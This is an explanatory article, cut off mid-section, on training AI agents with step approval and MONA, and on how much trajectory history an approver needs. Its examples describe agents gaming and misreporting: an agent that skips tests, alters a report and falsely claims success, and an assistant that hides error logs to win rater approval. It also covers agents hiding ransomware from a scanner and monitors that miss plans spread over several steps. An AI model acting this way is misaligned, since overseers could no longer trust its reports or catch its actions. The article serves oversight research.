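# How much of an AI agent's trajectory should the approver of each step see?

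## What step approval is, and what "myopic" refers to

Step approval is a way of training AI agents. The term "AI agent" now refers to a language model that works on a task by writing messages, running commands and editing files, then reading the results and acting again. In step approval, an approver, who may be a person or another model, scores each action, and training makes that action more or less likely according to its own score. Training more commonly rewards the agent for how the whole task turned out.

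Safety researchers proposed step approval because rewarding an agent for final results can teach it long, opaque schemes that produce good-looking results by bad means. Scoring each step separately should remove the incentive for such schemes, but people disagree about how much the approver should see. An approver who sees only the single step may approve part of a plan whose harm lies in the combination of several steps, while one who also sees the final result may start scoring that result, which would bring back the incentive.

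### Agents, rewards and credit

A *step* is one unit of agent behaviour that receives its own approval, such as a message, a command or a batch of actions. Its size is partly up to the designer. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), the paper at the centre of this debate, ends a step where the agent next gets a reward or a response it could react to. By that rule, a long script that returns nothing to the agent until it finishes is a single step. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and steps in one attempt at a task. A state is the situation at a given moment, including the conversation so far, the files on the disk and the web page on the screen. *History* is everything in the trajectory before the step being judged, including the results of earlier steps.

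An agent's trajectory usually runs from 10 to more than 100 turns, according to *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of training methods for language-model agents. In one software-engineering setup that Zhang cites, agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write).

In reinforcement learning, the agent makes many attempts, each attempt earns a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that behaviour which earned more becomes more likely. Often the only reward comes at the end and depends on whether the task was solved. The algorithm then has to work out which of the 64 turns deserve the credit, a problem known as *credit assignment*. Some widely used methods give every part of the trajectory the same credit. As Zhang points out, dozens of correct actions that follow one wrong tool call at turn 3 then get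 the same penalty as the wrong call. Similarly, a bad step in a successful attempt gets strengthened along with the good ones.

That would be merely inefficient if rewards always measured what designers wanted, but they don't always do so. In *reward hacking*, an agent earns high reward through behaviour the designer would reject if they understood it. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two kinds. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In multi-step reward hacking, the undesired strategy takes several steps, at least two of which are jointly necessary for the high total reward but insufficient on their own.

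Here is an invented example, which later sections use again. A company tells an agent to speed up a slow test suite, the set of automatic checks that programmers run to see whether their code still works. The agent:

1. skips some unreliable tests;
2. changes the report so that skipped tests count as passed;
3. edits code those tests covered;
4. reports that everything passes.

Step 1 looks ordinary because programmers often skip unreliable tests. Step 2 is the most suspicious, but someone who did not know about step 1 could take it for a cosmetic change to a noisy report. Step 3 is the kind of edit the company asked for, and the message in step 4 matches what the report shows. Together, the steps leave the company with altered code that nothing checks and a report that hides this. This is a *distributed plan* because its harm lies in a combination of steps that are each acceptable alone.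 It also fits the definition of multi-step reward hacking if the company rewards a fast test suite with no failures or gaps. Skipping tests without changing the report leaves visible gaps, and changing the report without skipping tests gains nothing.

### Two training objectives

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. The clearest way into it is to set its objective beside the ordinary one. Write $s_i$ for the state at step $i$, $\pi$ for the agent's policy (its rule for choosing a step in a given state), and $r$ for the reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy

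$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\Big( r(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, \pi(s_j))\Big]\Big)$$

At each point, the agent chooses the step that maximizes the reward now plus the rewards expected over the rest of the trajectory, up to its last step $T$. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. The agent learns long plans because of the sum inside the brackets. Training still strengthens a step with zero or even negative reward if it sets up a large reward later, whether or not any human understands why the step helped.

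Myopic optimization deletes the sum:

$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\, r(s_i, \pi(s_i))$$

Only a step's own reward now reinforces it, which is equivalent to setting $\gamma$ to zero in the ordinary objective. The *optimization horizon*, the number of steps over which later rewards can strengthen an earlier step, has shrunk from the whole trajectory to one.

On its own this would make a poor agent for most long tasks, since nothing in training favours groundwork. MONA therefore puts the foresight into the reward:

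$$\pi(s_i) = \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi}\big( r^{I}(s_i, \pi(s_i)) + r^{A}(s_i, \pi(s_i)) \big)$$

The term $r^I$ is any immediate reward from the task itself. The approval, $r^A$, is the approver's estimate of how much this step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice, and that a designer may produce one combined score.

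Made-up numbers for the test suite show the difference. At step 2 the agent can alter the report or leave it alone. An approver who knows about the skipped tests gives altering the report 0.2 and leaving it alone 0.6. The code edit in step 3 earns 0.5 either way. The last step earns 3 if the report shows no gaps and 1 if it shows skipped tests. With no discounting, ordinary reinforcement learning credits the alteration with 0.2 + 0.5 + 3 = 3.7 and the honest choice with 0.6 + 0.5 + 1 = 2.1, so training strengthens the alteration even though the approver disliked it. MONA compares 0.2 with 0.6 and strengthens the honest choice. No one had to detect the scheme as a scheme. It was enough that the alteration looked worse than the alternative at the moment of choosing, and that the 3 points at the end could not reach back to it. (The paper also proves a theorem about which later states and rewards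 a MONA agent has an incentive to control.)

The method does not address single-step reward hacking. An agent trained this way is still rewarded for making its current step look better to the approver than it is.

### Which part is short-sighted

The word "myopic" is confusing because it describes the optimizer in MONA but not the approver. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a blog post also called *MONA*, distinguish "foresight-via-optimization" from "foresight-via-reward". In foresight via optimization, the algorithm learns by trial which actions lead to reward later, through the sum in the ordinary objective. In foresight via reward, a person or model considers which actions will turn out well later and scores them accordingly. MONA removes the first and relies on the second, so the approver should look as far ahead as possible, with help from research teams or long forecasting exercises if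 necessary.

To "keep approval myopic" could mean either of two things. One is to withhold *observed outcomes*, meaning what actually happened after the step, as opposed to what the approver predicted. The other is to withhold the history as well, so that the approver judges the step with little or no context. Under either reading, the approver should still look ahead. If neither the agent nor the approver did, the agent would have no training signal for actions whose benefits come later, and Farquhar and colleagues think that is good enough only sometimes.

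MONA requires only that outcomes be withheld, so that approval does not depend on direct observation of the step's consequences. In a reply to a reader under the blog post, Shah assumed that the approver sees the history. The reader had worried that approvers would reward useless actions. Shah gave the example of an agent that is booking a restaurant table and clicks on "Menu" by mistake. An approver who can see that the click led nowhere will approve of going back, and is unlikely to make the same mistake twice. The MONA objective does not require showing the approver the step without its history, so anyone who wants to do that needs a separate argument.

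The same fact can be an outcome for one step and history for the next. After step 2 of the example, the report shows no skipped tests. The approver shouldn't see that report when judging step 2, because it is an observed outcome of that step, but can see it when judging step 3, because by then it is history. A blanket rule against showing results to approvers would therefore hide ordinary history too. A workable rule withholds only the outcomes of the step being judged, and it protects against anything only if the score for step 3 counts toward step 3 alone.

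### Three choices that people run together

A designer of step approval has to decide how far back the approver sees, whether the approver sees what follows the step or only predicts it, and how far back credit goes. People often confuse these choices when they argue about "context". In the test-suite example, changing any one of them alone can make training favour the altered report. The numbers are again invented.

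| Arrangement at step 2 | Credit for altering the report | Credit for leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Approver sees step 1, only predicts what follows; credit stays with the step | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Same, but the approver does not see step 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Same as the top row, but the approver first sees the clean final report | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Same as the top row, but later rewards count towards the step | 3.7 | 2.1 |

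In the second row, the approver mistakes the alteration for tidying up, which is what people who want the approver to see the full history worry about. The third row is *hindsight approval*, which the approver gives after seeing what followed. Richard Ngo, a critic of myopic training, calls training on it "semi-myopia". People who oppose giving the approver rich context worry about this case. Hindsight doesn't always raise the score, since an approver who watched a bug slip through the missing tests would mark step 2 down. It misleads the approver when the visible result looks good but isn't. The last row is ordinary reinforcement learning, where what the approver sees makes little difference because the 3 points at the end far outweigh any score a careful approver gives at step 2.

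None of the three is a plain yes or no. An approver who sees far back can still miss something relevant, because a log of past actions leaves out much of the state. For example, the log for step 1 might list the tests the agent skipped without showing which code they covered. Zhang constructs an extreme case in which two worlds produce identical text, actions and rewards, but the action helps in one and harms in the other. No method that uses only those records can distinguish the two worlds.

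How far ahead the approver can see may also vary. For an agent that operates a computer, Shah would let the approver see the state immediately after the action, but nothing later, because that "seems safe" and would catch silly mistakes. The optimization horizon can also be any length from a single step, where credit stays with that step, to the whole trajectory, where credit is passed back across all the steps.

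### Where the idea came from

Paul Christiano described "approval-directed agents" in 2014. Such an agent takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly after thinking it over at length, whereas a goal-directed agent takes whichever action it expects to lead to the best result. Farquhar and colleagues say they aim for something conceptually similar with their own approval term.

*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, written by Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought in 2022, applies the contrast to machine learning generally. It places systems on a spectrum. At one end are systems that people build from understandable sub-tasks and supervise at each step of reasoning, and at the other are systems that an algorithm tunes end to end on final results. For example, an adviser on business decisions that is trained on outcomes learns the actions that look good once the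 returns are known, while one trained on process imitates actions that look good to a human supervisor beforehand, after a thorough evaluation with AI tools. Stuhlmüller and Byun prefer process because questions such as the effects of a policy over decades have no outcomes to train on, and because a sufficiently capable system will find ways to game whatever outcome measure it gets.

The writer Holden Karnofsky took up the idea, crediting Christiano as its main source, and it proved easy to misread. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, reports needing a 7,000-word comment thread with Karnofsky to understand the proposal. Byrnes had assumed that its safety came from limiting how much hidden thinking the AI could do between visible steps, which may well be what Ought had in mind. In Karnofsky's version, the AI could brainstorm unobserved for five hours and the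 scheme would still count as process-based, provided the AI had no contact with the outside world during that time.

On this account, the important feature is the path of the training signal. The AI thinks inside a sealed environment and proposes a step, such as sending a certain email. For a small fraction of proposals, the trainers freeze everything and audit the proposal without carrying it out. They then use the verdict to update the model only for what it did since the previous step, and treat everything earlier as fixed. In the table's terms, credit stays with its step, and the approver predicts the step's outcome without seeing it. Byrnes thought the problem would be how far back the auditor sees, since the AI has worked through the whole project and the auditor has not.

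MONA formalizes the same idea and tests it in experiments. When Byrnes asked, Shah confirmed that the idea was the same and traced it to Christiano, partly through Jonathan Uesato, who had worked on step-level feedback at DeepMind.

### How ordinary process supervision differs

Byrnes had asked because the MONA paper treats "process supervision" as something else, which matches how the literature uses the term. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) defines it as rewarding each correct step of reasoning, whereas outcome supervision rewards a correct final answer. This definition doesn't specify whether a step also gets credit for later scores. Standard reinforcement learning credits a step with its own score plus the discounted scores of all the steps after it. The agent therefore still optimizes the ordinary objective, with more reward terms, and learns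 steps that both look good and set up high rewards later. Shah called the choice of whether to pass credit backward a "semi-orthogonal axis" to the choice between process and outcome feedback. In the paper's main experiments, MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning got exactly the same feedback and differed only in the backward flow of reward.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) show in *Stop Summation* that the backward flow of credit can harm training on mathematics. They trained models on scores for each reasoning step and added the scores up in the standard way. Steps in which the model thinks aloud about the problem tended to score well, and summing gave each of them credit for the ones that followed, so the model learned to produce only such steps and never solve anything. They fixed this by valuing each step by the lowest score from that point onwards instead of the total. This stabilised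 training, but it isn't myopic, because credit still flows backwards. Every step before the worst one receives the worst one's score.

The contrast has exceptions among the papers that Farquhar and colleagues cite for process supervision. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on single steps of mathematical solutions, but used them to train a model that picks the best of many finished solutions. They did not train the solver by reinforcement learning, so no credit was passed between steps.

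Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) did train the solver in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, and one of their variants is myopic, though they don't call it that. It treats each step as a separate episode. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, a reward model picks the best, and the process repeats from there. The trained model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, against 12.7% for a variant that chose among whole solutions using a reward model trained on final answers. Giving up credit across steps seems to have made almost no difference to accuracy, though the two variants also differ in their reward models, and grade-school word problems offer little scope for long plans. The human annotators behind the step scores could see the model's entire solution and a reference answer, so their judgments were not purely forward-looking.

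Recent agent training tends to mix both kinds of reward. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a video-editing agent trained with step scores from a judge model and a reward for the finished result. When the step scores had a fixed weight, they kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward fell, and the agent did worse than one trained on outcomes alone on all but one type of task. The agent probably overused behaviors the judge scored highly, such as inspecting and reflecting, until it ran short of turns to finish the job. The researchers fixed this by fading out the step scores between updates 20 and 30, leaving the outcome reward to guide training.

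MONA does the opposite. It keeps the step scores but doesn't let the outcome affect the reward for earlier steps. The better approach depends on whether the step scores or the outcome measure is more trustworthy. For the video editor, it was evidently the outcome. In the test-suite example, the outcome measure is the report that the agent altered in step 2, so giving it more weight would strengthen the incentive to alter it.

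## The argument for showing the approver the whole history

Step scores can safely replace the final result only if the approver can tell good steps from bad ones. The main reason to show the approver the whole history is that the approver can't judge some steps without knowing what came before.

### One step, two histories

The argument rests on three premises:

1. Some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that are acceptable alone.
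2. The harm in such a plan lies in a relation between steps, as when one step hides what another did.
3. An approver who gets the same view after two different histories must give the same verdict after both.

It follows that only history, or some trace of it in the current state, can separate the harmful case from the harmless one.

Take step 2 of the test-suite example, in which the agent makes the report count skipped tests as passed. At one company, the agent has just skipped tests that cover live code. At another, the only skipped tests cover code that the company deleted last year, so counting them as passed hides nothing. The edit to the report is the same in both places, character for character. An approver who sees only the edit will approve it at both companies or reject it at both, and will be wrong at one of them. A cleverer approver would do no better. In symbols, let $v(h,a)$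 be what the approver sees when the agent takes step $a$ after history $h$, and let $A$ be any rule for turning a view into a verdict. Then

$$v(h_1,a)=v(h_2,a)\ \Rightarrow\ A(v(h_1,a))=A(v(h_2,a)).$$

An approver who can't see the history is equally likely to approve the same edit whether that history is harmful or harmless, even if their verdicts are partly random. When harmful histories are rare, such an approver makes the fewest mistakes by approving the edit every time, and so misses every harmful case.

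Premise 3 is close to a truism. The approver could ask the agent what it did earlier, but the answer would then be part of the view, and the agent would have written it. Premise 1 only requires that some such plans exist, and the experiments described below leave it fairly open how common they are. The conclusion is also weaker than "show the approver everything", since at step 2 the approver only needs to know that the agent has just skipped tests on live code.

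### Adding up weak evidence

History can also help when no single fact is decisive. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 runs follows a bad plan, and that each of the four steps is three times as likely in a bad run as in an honest one. By Bayes' rule, each step multiplies the odds of a bad plan by three:

$$\frac{P(\text{bad}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}{P(\text{honest}\mid x_1,\dots,x_k)}=\frac{P(\text{bad})}{P(\text{honest})}\times\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{P(x_i\mid\text{bad})}{P(x_i\mid\text{honest})}$$

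| Steps the approver combines | Odds of a bad plan | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3 to 999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9 to 999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27 to 999 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81 to 999 | 7.5% |

If the company sets an alarm at 5%, only an approver who combines all four steps would trigger it. Four approvers who see one step each would all arrive at 0.3%, and an approver who sees the current step and the two before it would never get above 2.6%. Even when the alarm is triggered correctly, 37 of every 40 runs that trigger it are honest, so the sensible response would be a closer look.

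Lowering the alarm threshold doesn't solve the problem for approvers who see only single steps. Suppose each of the four steps occurs independently in 90% of bad runs and 30% of honest ones. An alarm triggered by any one of them would go off in 76% of honest runs. All four occur together in 66% of bad runs but only 0.8% of honest ones.

These sums assume that the steps are independent once we know whether the plan is bad, so that among honest runs, knowing that the agent took one step doesn't change the chance that it took another, and the same holds among bad runs. But in real work one job leads to the next, and a programmer who skips some unreliable tests may well go on to tidy the report and then edit the code. If each step after the first were only 1.5 times as likely under a bad plan as under an honest one, given the steps before it, all four steps would bring the probability of a bad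 plan to 1.0%, and the alarm wouldn't go off even with the full history.

Dependence between steps can also make history more valuable. An honest programmer who has just skipped tests has little reason to count them as passed. Suppose that, for an approver who knows about step 1, step 2 is 30 times as likely under a bad plan as under an honest one. The probability of a bad plan is then 8.3% after two steps, and the alarm sounds before the agent touches the code. An approver who sees only step 2 still puts it at 0.3%. This case is closer to a true distributed plan because the evidence lies in how the steps fit together.

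Defenders of myopic training reply that the approver need not detect the plan at all, only score each step sensibly.

### When history comes too late

At step 1 there is no history, so an approver with full access does no better than one with none. With the independent steps above, the difference is largest at step 4 (7.5% against 0.3%). But by then the agent has skipped the tests, altered the report and changed the code, and only the closing message is left to judge. An approver who can stop steps could still block the message and call someone in. In training where each step's score affects only that step, a low score for the message discourages the message but not steps 1 to 3.

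Early steps are hard to judge even for someone who has read the whole run. *Agent MechSuits* (2026), a study of agents that work through a command line, describes two ways to mislabel them. Annotators who mark every step of a malicious task as harmful confuse the task's aim with the step itself, while those who mark preparation as harmless understate its risk. The study marks only the steps that directly carry out an attack as harmful, but warns that the others are not risk-free. It also includes a separate evaluation with labels that take later harm into account.

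Many safety benchmarks don't test how well a judge does partway through a run. *ATBench* (2026), for example, has one verdict for each completed run and no labels for single steps.

### State outside the transcript

The approver of step 2 could learn about the skipped tests by opening the test settings, without reading step 1. A complete description of the present would be enough to predict what a step will do, since the past affects the future only through the present. History would then matter mainly as evidence of what the agent is trying to do.

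In practice nobody has a complete description of the present, and a transcript can lack the fact that matters most. *DriftNet* (2026), which concerns agents that attackers try to hijack through planted text, gives the example of forwarding a document. This may be routine or a leak, depending on whether the recipient is in the user's contact list, which the text of the step doesn't include. An approver with a single email and the contact list could therefore judge the step better than one with every message the agent ever wrote but not the list.

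Some evaluators now give judges the state of the agent's environment as well as the transcript. In *BARC-Bench* (2026), the judge receives the agent's whole run and the environment's final state, and it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers 90% of the time. A step approver should get the state from just before the step instead of the final state, which includes observed outcomes.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

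An approver with a partial view may make mistakes, and training makes this worse because it selects for behaviour that exploits them. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out the consequences for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, and their choices determine the reward.

In their model, the agent acts on the full state but the rater sees only observations. The rater forms a belief about what probably happened and tends to prefer the run with the higher expected value under that belief. Standard RLHF treats these choices as judgments of what really happened. It therefore maximizes $J_{\text{obs}}$, which is how good the agent's runs look to the rater on average, when the designer wanted $J$, which is how good they are. Write $E^+$ for the average amount by which the rater overestimates runs and $E^-$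 for the average amount by which the rater underestimates them. For any policy $\pi$,

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi)=J(\pi)+E^+(\pi)-E^-(\pi).$$

Suppose the policy that looks best differs from the policy that is best, and neither comes top on the other's measure. The policy that looks best then has a higher $J_{\text{obs}}$ but a lower $J$. By the equation, it must also have a higher $E^+$, a lower $E^-$, or both. Lang and colleagues call it *deceptive inflation* when a policy looks better and the rater overestimates it more, and *overjustification* when the rater underestimates a policy less but it does worse in reality. They prove that the policy that looks best must show at least one of these faults, provided that a given state always produces the same observation.

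Their example of deceptive inflation is an assistant that tries to install graphics software and can suppress error messages. When the log contains nothing about the software, the rater cannot tell whether the assistant never tried to install it or failed and hid the error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the installation works half the time, that success is worth 6 and failure −4, and that suppressing errors lowers the value by 1 in either case. Honest logging is then worth 1 on average and suppression 0. The rater gives every visible success 6. If the rater thinks an empty log has a 20% chance of hiding a failure, worth −5, and an 80% chance of meaning that the assistant did nothing, worth 0, it gets −1. The rater's average score is therefore 2.5 for suppression and 1 for honest logging. Training reinforces suppression, and would do so as long as the rater put the chance of a hidden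 failure below 80%. When Lang and colleagues simulated this example, the agent switched behaviour just where their theory predicted.

A suspicious rater creates the opposite problem. In the second example, the normal log shows nothing when an installation succeeds. If the rater takes this to mean that the assistant did nothing, the assistant learns to produce long, detailed logs that the rater would rather not read, which is called overjustification. An agent under step approval might similarly spend its steps documenting its work instead of doing it.

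The raters in this theory compare whole runs, but the reasoning should also apply to an approver who scores one step at a time, since a step that earns only its own reward is effectively a very short run. In the test-suite example, the approver who didn't know about step 1 scored the alteration 0.7 instead of 0.2. The extra 0.5 is overestimation, and training rewards the agent for it. Cutting off later rewards doesn't help, because the mistake is in the score for the step itself.

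If the training process knew exactly what the rater believed, it could correct for some of this. Lang and colleagues tried this in four toy cases where standard RLHF had failed, and it found the best action in three. The indistinguishability argument still limits the correction. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback reveals how the rater values the two cases separately. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops the idea of modelling the rater, but concedes that doing so precisely is unrealistic. *RLHS* (2025) extends the worry to raters who are unsure about the future as well as the past. The worry about the future applies to a step approver even with the full history, because the approver has to forecast what the step will lead to.

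### What AI judges do with more of the run

A judge may fail to use the relevant facts even when they are somewhere in view. Much of the evidence comes from studies in which a language model reads the record of a failed task and looks for the step that went wrong.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled 184 such records from 127 systems of cooperating agents, in a dataset called Who&When. Human experts marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest one whose correction would have turned failure into success. GPT-4o then tried to find both. In one version it read the complete log at once. In another it went through the log step by step, said each time whether the latest step was a mistake, and stopped at the first yes. These are the results when the judge also knew the correct answer to the task:

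| What the judge had to find | Whole log at once | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, in logs of up to 10 steps | 54.3% | 35.2% |
| Agent, in logs of up to 130 steps | 55.2% | 34.5% |
| Step, in logs of up to 10 steps | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Step, in logs of up to 130 steps | 5.3% | 7.0% |

Reading the whole log helped the judge work out who was at fault, but in the short logs it found the faulty step less often than random guessing would, which is right 19.1% of the time. This doesn't show that approvers should see less history, because the step-by-step judge also saw every earlier step. It lacked only the later steps, and it had a narrower question to answer each time. The step-by-step judge's lead in finding the faulty step also depended partly on knowing the correct answer to the task, which a live approver usually wouldn't know. Without that answer, its accuracy on steps in the short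 logs fell from 25.5% to 15.3%. In the longer logs, the whole-log judge came within five steps of the right one 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for the step-by-step judge.

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) later found the reverse ranking for steps. The study recorded 220 failed runs in more detail, including what each agent received as well as what it wrote. A judge that read everything at once found the decisive step 28.1% of the time, compared with 16.7% for one that went step by step. The definition of "decisive" may explain some of the difference. If a later checker should have caught an error and didn't, the study counts the checker's step as decisive, and a judge reading forwards cannot know when it reaches the error that the checker will fail.

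They also measured how accuracy changed when parts of the record were removed. A judge that could search the full record for details found the right step 30% of the time. Without the agents' inputs, that fell to 19%, and without background information about the system as well, it fell to 17%. Accuracy in naming the agent fell less, from 66% to 54%. Seeing the inputs an agent had at the time evidently helps a great deal in judging its step. Who&When leaves these inputs out, and Chen and colleagues found that in at least 21% of its cases developers could not reliably assign blame from the outputs alone.

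Stronger models haven't solved the problem. *FALAT* (2026) reports that the best model working alone had a step accuracy of 38.8% on the short Who&When logs and 18.9% on the long ones. A method that searches along the dependencies between steps raised these figures to 46.0% and 29.1%. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found no consistent gain from model size.

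However, all of this research looks for one decisive error, and a distributed plan doesn't have one. The newer dataset Who&When Pro also assumes that each failure has a single cause. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, which produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. Such data can show how well a judge searches a record, but not whether it recognizes a harmful combination of steps.

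The same limit applies to the most direct test of how much history a safety judge needs. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) had a model check the steps of coding agents, some of which went rogue by, for example, stealing data or giving themselves extra permissions. The model caught 58% of rogue runs when it saw only the current step, 60% with the three preceding steps, 62% with five and 60% with all of them. With 639 rogue runs, chance could shift each figure by about two points, so history made little or no difference. But every rogue run in the dataset contains a step that annotators marked as a violation, and when a single step is enough to identify a run as rogue, there is little reason to expect earlier steps to add much.

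History matters more when the harm is spread out. In *AgentHazard* (2026), the researchers split harmful tasks into instructions that look harmless one by one, and showed them to guard models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text. No guard model flagged more than 5% of the tasks from the first instruction alone. Given all the instructions together, the best flagged 27% and the others 15% to 17%. The extra context multiplied the detection rate several times over and still left most of the harm unnoticed. (The guard models read only the instructions, never an agent's actions, so this is indirect evidence about approvers.)

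*LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing the indistinguishability argument. It contains 100 pairs of office workflows. Both workflows in a pair end with the same action, but only one breaks a company policy. In one pair, the agent publishes a spring-sale update to a product page, and the required approval is on record in only one of the two workflows. In another pair, the agent submits a review form to a marketing partner, and the form contains either overall statistics or customers' names alongside what they bought.

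A judge that saw only the final action caught 9% of the violations. Even that 9% doesn't show that it could tell the pairs apart, since the same action should look just as suspicious in the harmless version. A judge that also had the history and the relevant records, with instructions to work out the state of the workflow before deciding, caught 96% of the violations and passed 94% of the harmless versions. Cong and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast is partly due to their choice of cases where the final action looks innocent. In four weeks of logs from a company's real marketing agent, the gap between the two kinds of judge was 49 percentage points instead of 87. That is still large and suggests that this kind of harm occurs in practice, though one agent at one company is weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere.

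Cong and colleagues also argue that the judge must reconstruct the state from the history, not just read it. A check that only read the earlier steps left 92% of the violations in place. Their evidence for this is weaker. The check took 31 milliseconds per action, against 430 for the successful judge, so it was probably a much simpler program. The successful judge also had approval records and similar information, and the headline comparison adds these and the history at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the transcript, the records or better reasoning about them. GuardAgent, a more capable system that reasons about the trajectory, left 39% of the violations in place.

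The question a judge is asked may matter as much as how much of the trajectory it sees. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tested a fairly small model that saw all of an agent's steps in both conditions. On 200 faulty runs in which the fault left the final reply unchanged, the model did 31 percentage points better when asked to assess the steps and name the one that failed than when asked to assess the outcome. On 50 runs with unsupported claims, there was no clear difference. *Red-Teaming Multi-Agent Attacks for Loss-of-Control Risks* (Kitaoka, Pham and colleagues, 2026) also found that a monitor can see every part of a harmful plan without recognizing the plan.

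Recognizing that something is wrong is easier than saying where. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 596 agent runs, averaging 24 steps, in which any danger comes from the agent's own mistakes and not from an attacker. The language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.34 out of 100 at telling risky runs from safe ones, but only 36.07 at locating the risky steps and naming the exact type of failure, even though locations up to three steps off counted as correct. During training, an approver needs something closer to the second skill, because each score has to go to a particular step.

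## The reply that training can remove the reason to plan

Defenders of myopic training accept that approvers often can't recognize a distributed plan, but argue that approvers may not need to. If later rewards never reinforce an earlier step, training can't teach an agent that skipping tests and then altering the report earns reward in combination, because neither step gets credit for what the other makes possible. Farquhar and colleagues compare the strategies that human experts understand to the area under a spotlight. Research on better oversight tries to widen that area, while MONA removes the agent's reward for going outside it.

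Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, studies agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. Training favours breaking the rule when the extra reward from the violation, $g$, exceeds the expected penalty, $pc$, where $p$ is the chance that the monitor catches it and $c$ is the penalty. Giving the approver more history is a way to raise $p$, while MONA lowers $g$ by removing any gain that arrives after the step. The difference matters because, as Baum points out, further training can make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers $p$ again.

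Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is trained to make a profit and discovers it can do so by emailing ransomware. A scanner on outgoing code catches the ransomware. If the developers then use the scanner as a penalty in ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may learn to compress the code so that the scanner misses it, because the later profits still reward that step. Under MONA, compressing the code earns no reward unless the approver thinks compression is useful, even if the approver never considered that it could be used to evade the scanner.

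### The causal diagram

Farquhar and colleagues prove a version of this claim with a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what affects what. Its nodes represent the agent's decisions, states of the world, and the rewards that training maximizes. The reward nodes are called utility nodes. An agent has a *control incentive* on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. In earlier work, Tom Everitt and colleagues gave the criterion that a diagram with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the node, to a utility node.

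The notation shifts here. In the training objectives above, $s_i$ was the state in which the agent chooses its step. In the theorem, $s_i$ is the state just after the action $a_i$. Under ordinary reinforcement learning every reward up to the end of the trajectory is a utility node, so for each later time $j$ the diagram contains the path

$$a_i \to s_i \to s_{i+1} \to \cdots \to s_j \to r_j .$$

Under MONA the only utility nodes for this decision are its own immediate reward and its own approval, and the only paths to them are

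$$a_i \to s_i \to r_i^{I} \qquad\text{and}\qquad a_i \to s_i \to r_i^{A}.$$

The action still affects everything that happens later, but no arrow leads from those later events to a reward for this decision. It follows (Theorem 3.1) that at action $a_i$, a MONA agent has control incentives only on the state just after the action, $s_i$, and the two rewards for that action, $r_i^I$ and $r_i^A$. An ordinary agent has control incentives on everything after that, from $s_{i+1}$ and $r_{i+1}$ to the end of the trajectory.

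The theorem holds however much of the history the approver has read, as long as later states don't influence the approval. (If the approver waits to see what happens, this adds an arrow from those states to $r_i^A$, and the path returns.) The theorem doesn't fully answer the demand for context, though, because the agent still has an incentive to influence $r_i^A$. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this includes an incentive to mislead the approver about where the step will lead. An approver who mistakes the altered test report for tidying up will still teach the agent to alter it. The theorem only shows that the reward for the completed scheme won't encourage step 2.

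How much protection that gives depends on how the approver rates the scheme's steps against the alternatives. Suppose the agent has five options at each of the four steps, the approver likes them all equally, and only one fits the scheme. An agent that picks at random completes the scheme once in 625 attempts on average. Ordinary reinforcement learning would reinforce those attempts if they led to a high final reward, while MONA gives them no extra credit. But if the approver prefers the scheme's option every time, MONA trains the agent to take all four steps even if it never planned the scheme, and the company ends up with the same unchecked code. Preventing that would require a better-informed approver.

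### Two experiments with identical feedback

Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two tasks, each two steps long. Ordinary reinforcement learning and MONA differed only in whether the reward for the second step also counted towards the first.

In the first task, called test-driven development, the agent reads a programming problem, writes ten tests for it and then writes code to pass them. A fixed Gemini model gives each test 1 point if its input is valid and its expected output is correct, 0.3 if only one of these is true and 0 if neither is. These points don't depend on whether the tests cover the whole problem. The code's score is the fraction of the agent's tests that it passes, minus a small penalty for length. The score for the tests counts a tenth as much as the score for the code. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers left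 room for improvement by telling it to act as a bad programmer. They think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

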